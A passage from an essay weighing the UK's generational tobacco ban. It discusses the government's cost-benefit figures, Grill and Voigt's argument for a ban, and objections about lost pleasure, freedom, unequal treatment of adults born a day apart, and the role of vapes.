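The omission affects how to treat the lost duty. Economists often leave taxes out of such totals, and here would-be smokers keep the money that the Treasury loses. But they also go without the cigarettes they would have bought with it. If those cigarettes, leaving aside the harm to health, would have been worth exactly their price to them, keeping the money makes would-be smokers no better off, the lost duty is a real loss, and the net benefit falls to about £2.3 billion. If the cigarettes would have been worth only half their price, would-be smokers gain about £18 billion by not buying them, and the net benefit is about £21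 billion. Both estimates of the net benefit ignore the tax on whatever people buy instead.

So lost enjoyment could change this total a great deal, whereas the FDA's economists could argue that it hardly mattered to their nicotine limit. This is mainly because the British assessment stops after thirty years. The department's model predicts no avoided deaths before 2044 and only about 2,600 in England by 2056, when the oldest people covered by the ban will be 47. By 2100 it predicts nearly 155,000, and the value of deaths avoided across the UK rises from £0.5 billion to £66.7 billion. If the department had counted lost enjoyment over the same thirty years, it would have included the pleasure people get from smoking at twenty-five but not most of the cancer they get at seventy.

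The productivity figure is also uncertain. It comes from the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, which compared the earnings and employment of smokers with those of other people. The department admits that the comparison may exaggerate the effect of smoking, since the two groups differ in other ways.

The government revised the assessment before it introduced the bill that became law. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2024), which reviews such assessments, reports a net benefit of £30.4 billion in the new version and names productivity gains and lost tobacco duty among the largest effects. The committee also criticises the department for including no plan to evaluate the ban.

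### Grill and Voigt's case for a ban

Grill and Voigt take enjoyment into account and still favour a stricter law, a complete ban on the sale of cigarettes. They assume the ban would work perfectly and compare it only with present policy. They concentrate on rich countries because a ban is harder to justify where smokers know more about the risks and can get more help to quit.

In their main argument, Grill and Voigt claim that an early death usually counts as a serious loss under all the main theories of well-being. Lifelong smokers die about ten years early on average, and people who quit at 40 gain about nine of those years.

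They also argue that a ban would reduce inequality. In the British figures they cite, 30% of people in routine and manual jobs smoked, compared with 16% of managers and professionals. By 2022 the Department of Health and Social Care put the figures at 22.8% and 8.3%, so smoking had fallen in both groups but the relative gap had widened. Poorer smokers try to quit about as often as richer ones but succeed less often. Many anti-smoking policies therefore help the better-off most, while an effective ban would make everyone quit.

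Grill and Voigt weigh three losses against these gains, the first of which is a loss of freedom. Removing an option is worse the more people want to use it, and the more they want to have it even if they never use it. A non-smoker might want cigarettes to be on sale so that she can resist them, but Grill and Voigt give this little weight compared with what smokers stand to gain.

A ban also overrides people's choices. Unlike Goodin and Conly, Grill and Voigt think even a choice shaped partly by addiction or irrationality deserves some respect. They imagine a 21-year-old who smokes because she is sure she will never want to live past forty. A government has reason both to respect her choice and to protect the rest of her life. But about a third of smokers would like a ban, and respecting their choice is a reason for one. A smoker might ask the government to keep cigarettes out of the shops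 just as she asks her partner to keep them out of the house. A ban would also free people from an addiction that makes it harder to run their own lives.

Some people would lose more enjoyment than they gained in health. Grill and Voigt's clearest example is someone who smokes a cigar a few times a year. Heavy smokers who are very old or terminally ill might also lose more than they gained. Licences could help some of these people, though Grill and Voigt admit that this would not solve the problem completely. They think that these groups are small, and that the gains to everyone else far outweigh the losses. They do not expect the argument to extend easily to alcohol or dangerous sports, since it depends on cigarettes being both very harmful and very addictive.

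Grill and Voigt consider the case for a ban even stronger for people who have not yet had the chance to smoke. These people will have no withdrawal symptoms and no friends who expect them to smoke, and may think of cigarettes as a historical curiosity. A few would have been better off smoking, but Grill and Voigt expect this group to be a much smaller share of the population than smokers who oppose a ban are today.

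They add that people who care more about freedom than they do will probably still favour a ban after looking far enough ahead. But looking further ahead increases both the number of people the ban saves and the number it restricts. If a ban did the average person more harm than good, it would do more harm the longer it lasted. A long view helps their case only because people who never start smoking lose less than people who have to stop, so it matters how much less they lose.

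### Two criticisms of the weighing

One critic, who agrees that a ban is morally permissible, asks what unit Grill and Voigt use to weigh well-being against autonomy, and they do not give one. Someone who thinks informed smokers are responsible for their own illnesses can accept every statistic about lung cancer and still reject the ban.

The lack of a unit does not defeat the argument, since people often choose sensibly between a better-paid job and one with shorter hours without a formula for comparing them. But without a unit, Grill and Voigt have little to say to someone who weighs things differently. They could appeal to consistency, since most people accept seat-belt laws and so already give up some freedom for safety. That would show that health can outweigh freedom, but a seat belt burdens a driver far less than a ban burdens a contented smoker.

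The philosopher Mathieu Doucet argues that Grill and Voigt's two simplifications, assuming that a ban would work and comparing it only with present policy, greatly overstate its benefits and hide its most significant costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking would kill 100 people in a town under present policy. Higher taxes and better help with quitting would prevent 80 of these deaths, and a ban with some smuggling would prevent 90. The ban saves 90 lives compared with present policy, but only 10 compared with the best alternative. People who enjoy an occasional cigar lose just as much in either case. Smuggling is a further cost, which Grill and Voigt exclude by assuming that the ban would work. An article in The Critic predicts that the British law will enrich criminal gangs.

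In its more realistic model, the department assumes that the rate at which people covered by the ban take up smoking will fall by 30% a year rather than to zero at once, because some will still get cigarettes from friends or careless shopkeepers. On that assumption, England would still have about 730,000 smokers in 2056, compared with 2.4 million without the ban.

### Is a pleasure lost if the desire for it never forms?

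Suppose two women would both enjoy a cigar at family weddings. Ruth was born in 1970 and has smoked one at every wedding for years. Ella will be born in 2030 and, because of the ban, will never try one. Ruth would miss cigars if the government banned their sale to her, but Ella will not miss them and may never think about them.

A hedonist should say that Ella still loses something, unless she finds an equal pleasure to replace it. The hedonist compares Ella's life under the ban with the one she would otherwise have had, which contains more pleasure. Ella is worse off even though she is unaware of the difference. Ruth would lose more because she would also be disappointed.

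Ella loses little from the ban compared with what a heavy smoker gains. Suppose she would have smoked four cigars a year for fifty years, each lasting 45 minutes and making that time twice as pleasant as usual. She misses pleasure equivalent to 150 ordinary hours. A heavy smoker who dies ten years early loses about 58,000 waking hours. Leaving aside whatever the heavy smoker enjoyed, a hedonist could accept Ella's loss for nearly 390 people to prevent one such death. Someone who compares individual complaints, as Scanlon does, would also side with the heavy smoker.

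On the simplest desire theory, Ella seems to lose nothing, because she has no desire for a cigar that the ban could frustrate. But this depends on whether creating a desire and then satisfying it makes someone's life better. If it does, Ella misses out on a series of satisfied desires, and people also benefit from taking Parfit's addictive drug. A desire theorist who wants to avoid that conclusion about the drug has good reason to say that Ella loses nothing.

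However, the same reasoning gives a strange result for better things than cigars. If a government banned music for everyone born after a certain date, so effectively that they never heard a tune, nobody would want music by the end of the century. Few of us would conclude that nobody had lost anything.

A desire theorist could answer that people would want music if they knew what it was like. But Ella might also want cigars if she knew what they were like. She would want one if she had acquired the taste, but if she knew all the facts without having acquired it, she might decide that learning to like cigars was not worth the trouble. The theorist has to say which of these informed desires counts, and neither choice is obviously right.

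A better answer is that a cigar would serve other desires Ella has, such as wanting to relax with her family and mark the occasion. Champagne or dancing might serve these nearly as well, whereas very little could replace music. A hedonist can give a similar answer, since Ella loses little pleasure if something else makes the wedding almost as enjoyable. The two theories then differ only about what the cigar alone could give her, which is probably a small part of its value to her.

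Cutler and colleagues claim that people who never start smoking lose nothing, because they never acquire the taste. Desire theorists can mostly accept this, but hedonists can accept it only about relief from withdrawal, not about the pleasure Ella would have had. Because dependent smokers do most of the smoking, the claim may be nearly right for the population as a whole but wrong about her.

Some people born after the cut-off will acquire a taste for smoking anyway, on holiday or from an older friend, and the ban will frustrate a desire they actually have. Others will never want to smoke but will resent not being allowed to decide. On a desire theory, both groups lose something too.

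### Withdrawing a freedom and withholding it

People who favour ending tobacco sales often argue that if someone invented cigarettes today, no government would allow them. In 2016 the philosopher Andreas Schmidt examined this argument by asking whether withdrawing an option people already have interferes with their freedom more than withholding a similar option they do not have. He thinks it often does, but that for tobacco the difference gives governments only a very weak reason to leave things as they are. If they would be right to keep a new product like cigarettes off the market, they have reason to phase out the existing one.

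In *Don't Mess with My Smokes*, Bovens (2016) agrees that governments should try to reduce smoking but thinks that Schmidt gives too little weight to the difference between not encouraging a habit and taking it away. Another country might have good reason not to encourage English drinking habits, he argues, but closing pubs in England would destroy something around which many people have built their social lives. Smoking can matter to people in a similar way. A former smoker told Bovens that quitting was like taking a pill that replaced all food, because you would never be hungry but would miss eating with the people you love.

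Bovens still thinks smokers have a weaker case than drinkers, for two reasons. Many people drink too little to do themselves much harm, but few are "innocent smokers" whose habit has no effect on their health. And people who have quit smoking tend to think it was worth the effort, while villagers who lose their pub go on regretting the loss.

The British law seems well designed to meet Parsi's worry. People already old enough to buy tobacco can continue to do so, while the law withholds it from younger people, most of whom have not yet built any part of their lives around smoking. The indoor smoking ban in Illinois, which Parsi describes as a subtler form of withdrawal, did almost the reverse, because adults could still buy cigarettes but could no longer smoke them in the places they were used to. The British approach is kinder to existing smokers than a complete ban, and it preserves more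 of the enjoyment that people would miss.

But for decades Ella will see older people buy cigarettes that shops are not allowed to sell her. Schmidt also considered this kind of concern, about people's standing and the power others have over them. Bovens reports that Schmidt thought tobacco policies need not make smokers feel inferior or leave them at other people's mercy, provided that governments act democratically, openly and accountably. Bovens is less confident. He points to smokers who are poor, in prison or in mental hospitals, and thinks governments should consult them before deciding what to restrict. According to Medical Xpress' *Freedom-based considerations for withdrawing, withholding options* (2016), Sarah Conly also discussed status in her reply to Schmidt.

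### Two adults born a day apart

Under Mill's harm principle, a competent adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to stop her from smoking. A generational ban is open to a further objection, because it permanently gives some adults less freedom than others.

Suppose one man was born on 31 December 2008 and another on the following day. In the summer of 2060 both are fifty-one. Neither has ever smoked, both understand the risks, and each would like to buy a cigar for his daughter's wedding. A shop may sell one to the first man but not to the second. The second is no less mature or well informed, and the cigar is no more dangerous to him. An ordinary age limit does not have this effect, because everyone eventually becomes old enough, and neither does a complete ban, because it applies to everybody.

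The objection is stronger because the members of Parliament who passed the law kept a freedom for themselves that they denied to younger people. Nobody covered by the ban was old enough to vote in the 2024 election that chose the House of Commons. Schmidt's condition that governments act democratically is therefore harder to meet here than for a tax or ban that also affects current voters. People born after 2008 may later elect a government that repeals the law, but they will be a minority of adults for many years.

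A supporter of the ban could reply that any cut-off date is somewhat arbitrary. The state pension age also depends on date of birth, so people born a day apart may qualify at different ages. But a higher pension age only delays the pension, while the tobacco ban applies for life.

A better reply is that older people are more likely to smoke already, and it would be cruel to make them stop. This justifies treating smokers differently from people who have never smoked, but neither of the two men has ever smoked. Licensing existing smokers would have followed the distinction more closely, but they would have had to register, and some teenagers might have started smoking in time to qualify. A shopkeeper can also check a date of birth easily. These are sensible practical reasons for using date of birth, though someone who cares strongly about equal freedom may think them too slight to justify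 a lifelong difference between adults.

The seriousness of the inequality depends partly on what the younger man is denied. If Parliament had denied him a vote or a profession, nobody would accept administrative convenience as an excuse. But it has denied him tobacco, which kills up to two thirds of regular smokers, according to an estimate cited by the Department of Health and Social Care. The older man might even complain that the government has protected his neighbour and not him. However, the ban protects the younger man only where smoking would have been bad for him, and one cigar at a wedding probably would not have been.

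Parliament could have treated all adults alike by banning tobacco for everyone, but existing smokers would have lost their enjoyment and gone through withdrawal. It could also have left tobacco on sale to all adults, but more people would have died. The generational ban spares existing smokers and prevents some of those deaths, but it treats the two men unequally.

### What vapes change

The younger man can still buy a vape. Grill and Voigt thought that e-cigarettes could make a ban on ordinary cigarettes easier to accept, because they mimic smoking more closely than nicotine patches or gum do. According to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*, updated in November 2026, vaping is less harmful than smoking but not harmless, and its long-term effects are not yet known. People covered by the ban therefore keep legal access to nicotine and mainly lose the taste of tobacco and the rituals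 of smoking it. Even a hedonist should think this a much smaller loss than having no nicotine at all.

Vapes also reduce the good that a ban does, because some people would have chosen them anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regular smoking gives a woman 10 units of pleasure and 15 of harm, while vaping gives her 8 of pleasure and 2 of harm. Without vapes, a ban that stopped her from smoking would make her 5 units better off. If the ban leads her to vape instead of smoke, she is 11 units better off, although she has slightly less pleasure. If she would have vaped anyway, the ban doesn't improve her health.

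The article in The Critic argues that smoking was already disappearing in this way. It reports that the smoking rate fell from 30% in the early 2000s to 10.4%, and attributes most of the drop to vapes, nicotine pouches and heated tobacco. That may overstate their effect, since taxes and smoking bans also changed over the period. But the department itself expects smoking among adults in England to fall from 12.7% in 2023 to about 5% by 2056 without the ban. Its model leaves out future effects of vaping, so there may be less smoking for the ban to prevent than the department assumed.

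How much enjoyment people can get from vapes depends on the government's next decisions. The Act gives ministers powers to restrict vape flavours, packaging and display, and the government intends to ban vape advertising from June 2027. Clive Bates, in *Ten reasons to dislike the UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill*, sees these powers, new taxes on vapes and a ban on disposable ones as part of a wider hostility to safer substitutes. Ministers are worried about children vaping. The share of 16- and 17-year-olds in Great Britain who vaped rose from 5% in 2018 to 15% in 2023.

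Flavours have no health benefit in themselves, but they can protect smokers' health by making vapes, the less harmful product, pleasant enough to choose. The trade magazine Asian Trader reports a government estimate that restricting flavours might put up to about 13% of the former smokers who vape at risk of going back to tobacco. The government also cites an American study in which flavour restrictions led to 15 extra cigarettes being sold for each small vape pod that went unsold. The same flavours may attract teenagers who would otherwise neither smoke nor vape. Before restricting flavours, ministers need to compare the number of smokers who would no longer find vapes an adequate substitute with the number of children who would never start vaping.
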